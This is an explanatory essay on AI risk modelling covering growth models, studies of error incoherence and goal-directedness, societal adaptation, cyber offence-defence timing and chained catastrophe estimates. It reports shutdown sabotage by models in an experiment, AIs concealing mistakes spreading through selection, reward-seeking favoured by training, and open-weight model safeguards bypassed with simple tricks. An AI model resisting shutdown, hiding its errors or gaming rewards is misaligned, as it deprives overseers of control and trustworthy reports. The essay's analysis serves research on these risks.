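The number of AI agents grows with investment in computing hardware. These agents also work as researchers, which makes A grow faster. In Tool World, AI only makes human researchers more productive.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain parameters from wide ranges. Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, at 5.8% against 2.0%. The median gap was 2.6 points. By 2045 Agent World's economy was 3.6 times as large on average, but a few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median gap, it would be only about 1.65 times as large after twenty years.

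Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as limited by human population growth. Agent World removes that limit by making agents perfect substitutes for people. It grows faster almost entirely because of this difference in structure, though how much faster depends on the parameters.

We can test this by changing how people and agents combine. Suppose agents do 99 times as much work as the human workforce. With capital and technology fixed, Sytsma's formula multiplies output by 100^0.65, or about 20. Now suppose that a tenth of the work in every product still needs a person. Total work can then be at most ten times what the human workforce can do, so output can grow by a factor of at most 10^0.65, or about 4.5, however many agents there are. Sytsma acknowledges that Agent World would probably grow much more slowly if people and AI were complements.

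Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs. Sytsma attributes this to agents that were inefficient, short of computing power and only slightly better than people. Another reason may be how the equations count researchers. Suppose there are 1,000 human researchers, and tools make each of them 50% more productive. Tool World then has the equivalent of 1,500 researchers. But the equation for Agent World counts people as if they had no tools, then adds any agents. With 50 agents, each as good as two people, Agent World has the equivalent of only 1,100 researchers.

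A real economy with a few poor agents would presumably keep using its tools. In the model, tools add about 0.2 points to annual growth, and Tool World's average lead in the reversed runs was only about 0.1 points. Agent World's lack of tools could therefore explain the whole reversal. If Agent World kept its tools, it would almost always do at least as well as Tool World, as Gwern's short proof implies.

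Agent World also assumes that people have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Sytsma says so repeatedly and presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits. To show what people would give up by being cautious, Sytsma calculates how much extra output Tool World would need to be as attractive as Agent World. For someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.5, it would need 23% more.

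We can use that figure to add the missing risk. Suppose agents might destroy the economy at the outset, leaving no output. With a coefficient of 0.5, Agent World is still better if the chance of this is below 1 − 1/√1.23, or about 10%. With a coefficient of 1 or more, Sytsma's utility function assigns zero output a utility of minus infinity, so even the smallest risk would make Tool World better. (Jones's models avoid this by giving extinction a finite value.) The case for Agent World therefore depends on leaving out the risk of destruction, which is the main reason people give for avoiding such a world.

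### What each picture leaves out

A tool can be dangerous without having goals. Someone could ask it how to make a weapon, and the harm would come from the person. People can also come to depend on a tool so heavily that their approval means little. If checking an answer takes two minutes, one person can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If the system produces 10,000 in that time, the checker must skip almost all of them or approve them unread. Gwern compares this to drivers who follow their satnav without thinking. Satnavs also change the traffic they report on, because thousands of drivers take the same suggested short cut.

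Descriptions of AI agents tend to leave out their surroundings. An AI that plans to buy a data centre needs a bank account, a seller and a supply of electricity, and people can refuse it any of these. Companies decide what their agents may access, courts can hold the companies liable, and competitors can sell something more reliable. These constraints are missing from an argument that goes straight from an agent's goal to its control of the world. But the surroundings can also make it easier for an agent to gain control, since a company that fears its competitors may give its agents more access than it otherwise would.

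### Failure without a goal

AI might also act on its own without consistently pursuing any goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that people who fear misaligned superintelligence usually assume it will be "supercoherent", with all its behaviour serving one goal. Humans are intelligent but often a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. If AI is too, its failures may look more like industrial accidents than attempts to take over.

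Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea by giving AI models the same tasks many times. They divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the model's tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose error comes entirely from variance scores 1.

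Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors were. This was also true of longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The models seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

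Critics on LessWrong disputed what this means. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible. The link between long reasoning and incoherence might then reflect the questions rather than the models. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* adds that larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions.

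A more basic problem is that error-incoherence is a ratio, the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose a new model reduces squared bias from 0.30 to 0.01 and variance from 0.10 to 0.03. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.04, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 75%, even though the model makes far fewer mistakes of both kinds. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts and leaves bias unchanged. With ten attempts, the new model's error-incoherence would fall to 23%.

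The measure can also miss the kind of failure that people worry about most. Imagine an AI that behaves well in 999 runs out of 1,000 and competently pursues a harmful goal throughout the other one. Its failure rate is 0.001, so its squared bias is 0.000001 and its variance is 0.000999. By this measure, 99.9% of its error is incoherent. But if a company runs the AI a million times a day, it will pursue the harmful goal from start to finish in about 1,000 of those runs.

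A member of the paper's team agreed in the comments that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. They had studied whether errors are consistent between attempts, not whether a system stays on course within a single attempt. The experiments are good evidence that AI models often fail in unpredictable ways, but they provide little evidence about whether a more capable system could carry out a long harmful plan.

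### Do today's agents have stable goals?

By late 2026, people commonly use AI systems as agents that write and run code, search the web and work through long tasks without a person approving each step. Gwern was therefore right that people would want more than advice, and any forecast that assumes AI will only be a tool is out of date. But a system can act as an agent without having goals that last beyond its current task.

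Behaviour that seems to come from a lasting goal sometimes has a simpler explanation. In one experiment, researchers asked AI models to solve a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers made clear in the instructions that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, most of the resistance disappeared.

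In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) describe this case and argue that many studies mistake ambiguity or indifference for incoherence. They wrote 175 questions that were short, clear and either high-stakes or easy to answer well, and asked a model each one 20 times. Another AI then sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, so their answers to the same question were nearly always compatible.

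Models that researchers had retrained on narrow sets of bad examples did much worse, with averages of up to about 2.5. One of them, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Researchers use models like this as stand-ins for misaligned AI, so these results make such models weaker evidence about an AI that pursues a bad goal consistently.

The consistency of the leading models is some evidence against the hot mess theory, though Graham and colleagues don't claim it proves those models are coherent. They designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions. It also measures only models' statements, and the researchers cite other work in which models' stated preferences did not predict their behaviour on real tasks.

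Watching what an agent does isn't enough to tell whether it has a goal, because it may fail through lack of ability or behave well for reasons that won't last. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way through small mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference to its performance, as we would expect if it was aiming for the square. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal.

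But when they removed the door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its moves off the best path, 75% were towards the key. Someone who saw only those moves might conclude that its goal was to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the maze and plans for several moves ahead, which broadly matched what it did. This is better evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, but the instructions had supplied that goal, and only for one maze.

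A goal that lasts for one task may be enough to cause harm if the task is long. An agent told to keep a website running for a year has a reason all year to stop anyone from switching off the server.

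## Do people, institutions and AI systems stay as they are?

The longer an AI agent works on a task, the more time it has to do harm, but people also have more time to notice and respond. Many forecasts leave out this response, although epidemics show that it can make a large difference.

Suppose each person who catches a new disease passes it on to 2.5 others, as long as nobody is immune. If people never change their behaviour, the share z who eventually catch it is given by:

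z = 1 − e^(−2.5z)

Here e^(−2.5z) is the chance that a person escapes infection. The solution is z = 0.89, so 89% of people catch the disease. If it starts with one person in a million and each infected person infects others after five days, nearly all of these infections happen within four months.

Now suppose that people see less of each other as cases rise. They halve their contacts when 0.1% of the population catches the disease every five days, and cut them to 40% of normal when that figure reaches 0.15%. At that point, each case leads to 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 new case, so the epidemic stops growing. If cases fall, people increase their contacts and cases rise again, so each case continues to lead to about one new case. Only about 9% of people catch the disease in the first year.

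The disease's infectiousness is a parameter, and lowering it from 2.5 to 2 would reduce the first forecast only from 89% to 80%. Letting people react is a structural change, and it has a much larger effect. But if nothing else happens, the disease keeps spreading slowly until about 60% have had it. People's caution mostly delays infections, which helps most if someone develops a vaccine in the meantime.

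The reaction also has to be quick. If people respond to figures that are 20 days old, then when they hear that 0.1% of the population is catching the disease every five days, the true figure is already 3.6%. If the figures are 35 days old, more than half the population has already had the disease.

The first model treats people as a static population, whose behaviour stays constant. The second treats them as an adaptive population, whose behaviour or make-up changes in response to what happens in the model. Institutions and AI systems can also be modelled either way, but a 2026 workshop found that most models of AI risk are static.

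### How people might respond to AI threats

*Always Account for Adaptation*, a 2026 blog post, applies this contrast to AI. Its author recalls being convinced, while stocking up on beans in a mask in Helsinki in March 2020, that society would never respond to COVID in time. A week later the bean shelf was empty, and most countries went on to respond, many of them aggressively. The author thinks people who follow AI closely are now making the same mistake by assuming that society won't adapt to new capabilities.

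Most organisations have poor security against cyberattacks. The post argues that this may have been a sensible response to a small threat, since few people have lost much to hackers so far, and that plenty of cheap improvements remain if the threat grows. Many people draw nearly the opposite conclusion from poor security, and expect disaster once AI can do the hacking.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 10% chance a year of an attack that costs $1 million, and AI raises that chance to 40%. If the firms do nothing, their expected losses rise from $100 million to $400 million a year. If each firm can bring its risk back down to 10% by spending $50,000 a year, the total is $150 million, made up of $100 million in expected losses and $50 million in protection. The whole increase is the cost of protection, which fits the post's view that much of AI's impact will come from the cost of adapting to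 it.

Firms will pay for protection only if they bear enough of the loss. If patients or customers bear nine tenths of it, protection saves a firm $30,000 a year but costs $50,000, so the firm doesn't buy it and the risk stays at 40%. People have good reason to protect their own bank accounts, but a hospital or power company may have too little reason to protect everyone who depends on it.

The post makes a similar argument about planting text online to bias the AI models trained on it. If this were easy, advertisers and political groups would all do it. Developers would then have to clean up their data, or customers would learn not to trust the models. Either way, people are unlikely to rely widely on unreliable AI agents.

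Fake pictures and videos should also become less persuasive as people stop trusting footage from unknown sources. Genuine footage from bystanders will then be less useful too. Still, most of the information people act on is text, which has always been easy to fake.

How easily AI could persuade people of false claims depends on whether they adjust how much they trust convincing arguments. Suppose people come across a convincing argument for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Someone who starts out at 50% on a claim should be 80% confident of it after hearing a convincing argument. If AI can produce a convincing argument for 99% of claims, whether true or false, hearing one is no longer evidence, and the listener should stay at 50%. An audience that didn't adjust would still become 80% confident, so AI could talk it into almost anything.

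Rival persuaders also weaken each other's influence. According to the post, experts mostly disagree with news reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica swung a US presidential election, because other groups used similar tactics and those tactics didn't work very well.

A reader of the post replied that many people don't know what AI can do. The reader had watched a streamer play a quiz written entirely by AI and praise the writing, and only one other viewer seemed to notice or care. People like this will keep giving arguments written by AI the weight they would give a person's. Even if most voters adapt, the rest could decide a close election.

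The author makes an exception for capabilities that are secret, concentrated or sudden. People can't discount a kind of fake they have never heard of, and rival AIs can't expose a propaganda campaign if only one group has the technology. These conditions are likely to occur together, since a company that made a sudden breakthrough would be the only one to have it for a while and might keep it secret. The author expects that using such a capability aggressively would soon reveal it, but this is reassuring only if people can still respond after its first use.

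### Avoid, defend, remedy

Some adaptation to AI happens by itself, but much of it takes planning. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. They compare it to building flood defences, as opposed to cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

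In their account, harm has five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or restricting who can use it, works on the first two stages. Adaptation works on the other three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the wider damage.

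For example, criminals might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by making it harder to find out who works there. It can train staff and filter suspicious messages so that fewer attacks succeed. It can also keep misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to three larger threats, with examples such as these:

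| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made propaganda in an election | Make interference a crime | Help voters check where media came from | Investigate, and in extreme cases rerun the election |
| Cyberattack on power or water | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers | Use AI to find and fix flaws | Keep backups and practise repairs |
| AI making high-stakes decisions without oversight | Limit automation until systems prove trustworthy | Require human approval and audits | Remove harmful systems from their roles |

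The remedies get harder further down the table. Officials can rerun an election, but they can remove an AI from power only if they still have enough power themselves. Extinction has no remedy, so people can only avoid it and defend against it.

Road safety is an encouraging precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes how road deaths rose with the number of vehicles for decades, then began to fall from about 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, and speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving made drivers more careful. Anyone who assumed a constant number of deaths per vehicle would have forecast a continuing rise.

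But people had been driving for more than half a century by then. Smoking rates also took decades to fall after the dangers were widely known. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

### Do defenders have enough time?

Computer security offers the best evidence on timing, because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

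The head start didn't last long. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it was also good at building complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They were writing for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but others have found similar progress in open-weight models.

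Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimated that GLM-5.3 was as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested slightly older open-weight models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

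Defenders who get early access to a new capability have about half a year before anyone can download something similar. AI improves a lot in that time. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow 3.5-fold in six and a half months and tenfold in a year.

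Suppose attackers start using the best open-weight model as soon as it comes out, six and a half months behind the best closed one. Defenders have access to the closed model, but need time to put it to work:

| Time defenders need | Defenders' position | Length of task their AI can do, compared with the attackers' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.5 months ahead | 2.9 times as long |
| 3 months | 3.5 months ahead | Twice as long |
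| 6.5 months | Level | The same |
| 12 months | 5.5 months behind | About a third as long |
| 24 months | 17.5 months behind | About a thirtieth as long |

The doubling time affects the size of the lead, but which side is ahead depends only on whether defenders need more or less than six and a half months to put a new model to work. A software company might do this in weeks, whereas a hospital that has to replace old equipment could easily take years.

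Even when defenders fix flaws quickly, attackers can exploit them before the fixes reach users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, publishes the code for its security fixes before users receive them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 these published fixes and had it work out which flaws they were meant to repair. It then built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to visit a web page for an attacker to read files on their computer. Finding flaws faster could make this problem worse, since each published fix also shows attackers where to look.

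The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, similarly warned in June that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

#### How reliable are the two figures?

Time horizons measure neither hacking skill nor damage, so a tenfold increase doesn't mean ten times the harm. They are also less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift the estimated date at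 which AI reaches a given horizon by just over four months.

Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared horizons extrapolated from AI test scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress at METR's rate, and Naam thinks the gap is growing.

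If he is right, AI that can run long attacks on messy real systems is further away than METR's figure suggests, so defenders have longer to prepare. But this wouldn't lengthen their head start, because Epoch AI and AISI measured the lag in cybersecurity directly.

#### The same tools on both sides

Open-weight models help defenders too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that the AI company Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models. Safeguards had prevented the leading American models from helping.

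Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that most AI isn't inherently suited to either attack or defence, but that attacking often takes less coordination. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. If defenders fix 990 of 1,000 flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, the attacker has a 65% chance of finding at least one.

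Defenders would eventually win if software had a fixed stock of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose defenders fix half of all flaws each year. If new code adds 100 flaws a year, the number settles at 200. If people use AI to write much more code and add 600 flaws a year, the number settles at 1,200, even though defenders still fix half of them each year.

### AI systems as a population

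AI systems can also change as a group, even if no single system changes. Developers copy some, modify others and shut others down. Ecologists have long studied how populations grow and shrink, and some researchers now apply their methods to AI. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), for instance, derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

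*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population of AI agents that gain resources through successful cyberattacks and use those resources to add agents, while defences remove some. Whether the population takes off can depend on its size as well as on how capable each agent is.

Suppose each agent attempts one attack a week, each success pays for one new agent, and defenders shut down 10% of the agents every week. If the agents work alone, the population grows only if each attack has more than a 10% chance of success. If they work together, and each one's chance of success is 0.1% multiplied by the number of agents, the population grows only if there are more than 100 agents. With 50 agents, the chance is 5%, so they add 2.5 agents a week and lose 5, and the population dies out. With 200, the chance is 20%, so they add 40 and lose 20, and the population grows.

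Someone who tested a single agent would measure a success rate of 0.1% and might conclude that any number of such agents would be harmless. The paper therefore recommends deploying larger groups gradually and measuring how their abilities change with group size. The gain from working together is an assumption in the model, so only tests like these can show whether a real threshold exists.

### Which traits spread?

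Populations can also change in character through natural selection. This requires that members differ, that they pass on their differences to their copies, and that some of these differences affect how many copies each member leaves. AI systems can meet all three conditions. Companies release models that differ from one another, reuse designs and data from old models in new ones, and run more copies of the models that sell.

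In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait that a member has, and w is the number of copies it leaves. A bar and E both mean an average across the population, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a member and its copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. So the first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes made during copying.

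Suppose 1% of AI systems conceal their mistakes. They look more reliable than they are, so customers order 10% more copies of them. Let z be 1 for a system that conceals its mistakes and 0 for one that doesn't. The copies are exact, so the second term is zero. The first term is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 1.001, or 0.00099, which raises the share of these systems from 1% to about 1.1%.

The concealers' small advantage compounds. The ratio of concealers to other systems starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10% each generation, so they make up half the population after ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48, generations. That would take 12 years if companies replaced their systems every three months, but only 11 months if agents were copied every week.

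#### Wild animals or farm animals?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AIs, meaning ones that promote their own spread at the expense of others, including people. He argued that because companies and armed forces compete, they will hand more decisions to whichever AIs get results. AIs that deceive people, gain influence or resist being shut down may then spread, even if nobody wants them to.

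The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2024 that people do the selecting, so the evolution of AI looks more like the breeding of domestic animals. Breeding has made dogs and cattle much tamer than their wild ancestors. Customers want helpful and obedient AIs, so companies will copy those. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that AIs which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

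The Price equation is the same whether w, the number of copies, depends on survival and reproduction in the wild or on a farmer's choices. Knowing that people do the selecting therefore doesn't tell us what they will select for. The concealers in the example spread entirely because of customers' choices. Breeders also get traits they didn't want. For example, they selected dogs for flat faces and produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

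Human selection does give people a way to intervene. Suppose audits catch one in ten concealers each generation, before anyone copies them, and developers withdraw those caught. The concealers' advantage falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so their share shrinks. Retraining the copies of one in ten concealers instead would have nearly the same effect, through the second term of the equation. The audits don't have to be very good, because any detection rate above 9.1% is enough to shrink the concealers' share.

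But audits are a selection pressure too. If some concealers have only a 5% chance of being caught, their advantage is 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045. Starting from 1% of the population, they would make up half of it in about 104 generations. The audits would slow the spread of concealment, but the remaining concealers would be the ones that auditors were worst at catching.

The forecast of 48 generations also assumes that the 10% advantage never changes. In ecology, a newcomer's success usually depends on the species already present. *Towards a mathematical understanding of invasion resistance in multispecies communities* expresses a newcomer's initial growth rate as its average success against each resident species, weighted by how common each is, minus a term for the whole community's resistance to invaders. Customers could provide this resistance by becoming more suspicious as concealment spreads.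 If the concealers' advantage shrank steadily and disappeared once they made up 20% of systems, their share would level off at 20% and never reach half.

#### Selection during training

Something similar happens inside a single AI system during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and co-authors published a mathematical framework describing which traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking a high score for its own sake.

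Training an AI on varied tasks may favour a general strategy of seeking high scores over tricks that work on only one task. Suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts. If they are all at one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, the trick can earn a reward only ten times, but a strategy that works on every task can still earn one 1,000 times. Trying to help the user may also work on most tasks, so variety alone doesn't favour score-seeking over helpfulness. However, on tasks where the grader makes mistakes, an AI that seeks a high score will do better than one that tries to help.

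### When both sides adapt

Adding adaptation to a model can therefore raise the estimated risk or lower it, depending on who adapts. We can see this by letting the attackers adapt in the example of the 1,000 firms. Suppose they reinvest their profits in better attacks, which raises each unprotected firm's risk from 40% to 60% a year. Protection still costs $50,000 per firm and blocks three quarters of attacks, unless attackers find a way round it:

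| Who adapts | Risk per firm | Expected losses | Cost of protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | $400 million | None | $400 million |
| Only firms | 10% | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| Only attackers | 60% | $600 million | None | $600 million |
| Both, and protection still works | 15% | $150 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Both, and attackers get round it | 60% | $600 million | $50 million | $650 million |

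The $400 million forecast ignores adaptation, but that doesn't show that it is too high. A model in which only the firms respond gives a much lower total, and one in which only the attackers respond gives a higher one. If both respond, the total can be half the original forecast or well above it, depending on whether firms can update their protection faster than attackers learn to defeat it.

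## Is catastrophe a chain of steps or the failure of every safeguard?

How well people adapt is only one of the things that will decide whether AI causes an existential catastrophe. Anyone who wants a single probability has to divide the question into parts, estimate each part and combine the answers. The way they divide it can matter as much as the estimates. These three sets of inputs all sound moderate:

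| How the argument is divided | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps must all happen, each with an 80% chance | 0.8^6 | 26% |
| Four safeguards must all fail, each with a 20% chance of holding | 0.8^4 | 41% |
| Survival needs six things to go right, each with an 80% chance | 1 − 0.8^6 | 74% |

The first two calculations have the same form, because a safeguard that fails is one more step on the way to catastrophe. But a chain of steps gives a minimum for the total risk, since any missing route to catastrophe would add to it, while a list of safeguards gives a maximum, since there may be other ways to survive that aren't on the list.

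### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the best-known chain while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them. He estimated the chance that they will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each percentage assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

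| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
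| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the six steps. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers to treat the numbers as rough, since low and high guesses for the steps gave him totals from about 1% to about 40%.

The total probability should rise as steps come true. Someone who became certain of the first step, and learned nothing else, should divide the total by 0.65, that step's original probability, which raises it from 5.1% to 7.9%.

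### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with only two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways for one of the premises to fail:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard for anyone to build AI that powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
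- **Alignment:** powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues work out what several imaginary people should believe, given how likely each thinks each safeguard is to work if the ones before it have failed:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
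|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Someone who gives each safeguard a chance of between 5% and 25% should put the risk between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75^4 is 32%.)

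Cappelen and colleagues argue that each of these safeguards faces serious difficulties. A lasting ban, for example, would need the whole world to agree, but each country and company would gain by continuing to develop AI. They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%, and that anyone who puts it lower must be very confident about how humanity will survive.

But modest confidence in each safeguard is enough to bring the chance of catastrophe down to 5%. Four safeguards that each have a 53% chance of working will do it, and at 68% each the total falls to about 1%. Cappelen and colleagues suppose that there is an 80% chance of a plateau of either kind. To keep the total under 5%, there must then be at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds, which they consider a strong view. Yet two safeguards that each have a 50% chance of working give a 75% chance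 that at least one works, because 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Their totals are also hard to compare with Carlsmith's, because they cover the next few thousand years, while his covers only the years to 2070. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 5% between 2021 and 2070, and 86% over 2,000 years.

### Steps that happen together

Multiplying 80% by itself six times assumes that when one step happens, we learn nothing about the others. Suppose instead that there are two kinds of possible world. In 75% of them AI is hard to control and its developers are careless, so each step has a 98% chance. In the remaining 25%, each step has a 26% chance. The average for each step is still 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 26%, or 80%. But the chance of all six is:

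0.75 × 0.98^6 + 0.25 × 0.26^6 = 66%

A chain of steps can still give the right answer here, provided the chance of each step is updated for the earlier steps having happened, not kept at 80%. If the first step happens, we are more likely to be in the dangerous kind of world, so the chance of the second rises from 80% to 92%. The chance of the third is then 96%, and each of the others is about 98%. Multiplying these by the 80% chance of the first step gives 66%.

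Similarly, safeguards can fail together. If each of the four has a 98% chance of failing in the dangerous worlds and a 26% chance in the others, each has a 20% chance of holding on average. But the chance that all four fail is 69%, compared with 41% if they failed independently.

One step can also make another less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI causes a serious accident. Governments fail to restrict AI 30% of the time after an accident and 70% of the time without one, so they fail 50% of the time overall. The chance of an accident followed by inaction is then 15%, whereas multiplying the two 50% figures gives 25%. Carlsmith thinks failures might well lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements.

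A safeguard that works can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

If we know only that each of six steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all six could be anything from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always happen or fail together, and 0% if at least one fails in every possible outcome.

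### Why a long chain can understate the risk

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* collects the objections to long chains. Its main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most about a 2% chance overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%. Trump then won enough delegates to avoid the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention.

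Unlikely things happen, so Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was too low. The 25% is harder to defend. Silver knew he should take earlier stages into account when estimating later ones, but it is hard to predict how much four surprising victories would change your mind.

People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so dividing an argument into more steps lowers the overall probability. Someone who splits an 80% step into two equally likely steps should give each 89%, but may well give each 80% again. If every step gets 80%, the overall probability is 51% with three steps, 26% with six and 7% with twelve.

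Carlsmith's steps may have had this effect on other people. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, estimated the chance of each step and of all six coming true. According to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's account of the results, their median estimates for the steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their median estimate for all six together was 1%.

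Some of that gap could come from taking the median for each step before multiplying. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the probability of two steps. One says 10% and 90%, another 20% and 20%, and the last 90% and 10%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying the two medians gives 4%. But multiplying each forecaster's own estimates gives 9%, 4% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

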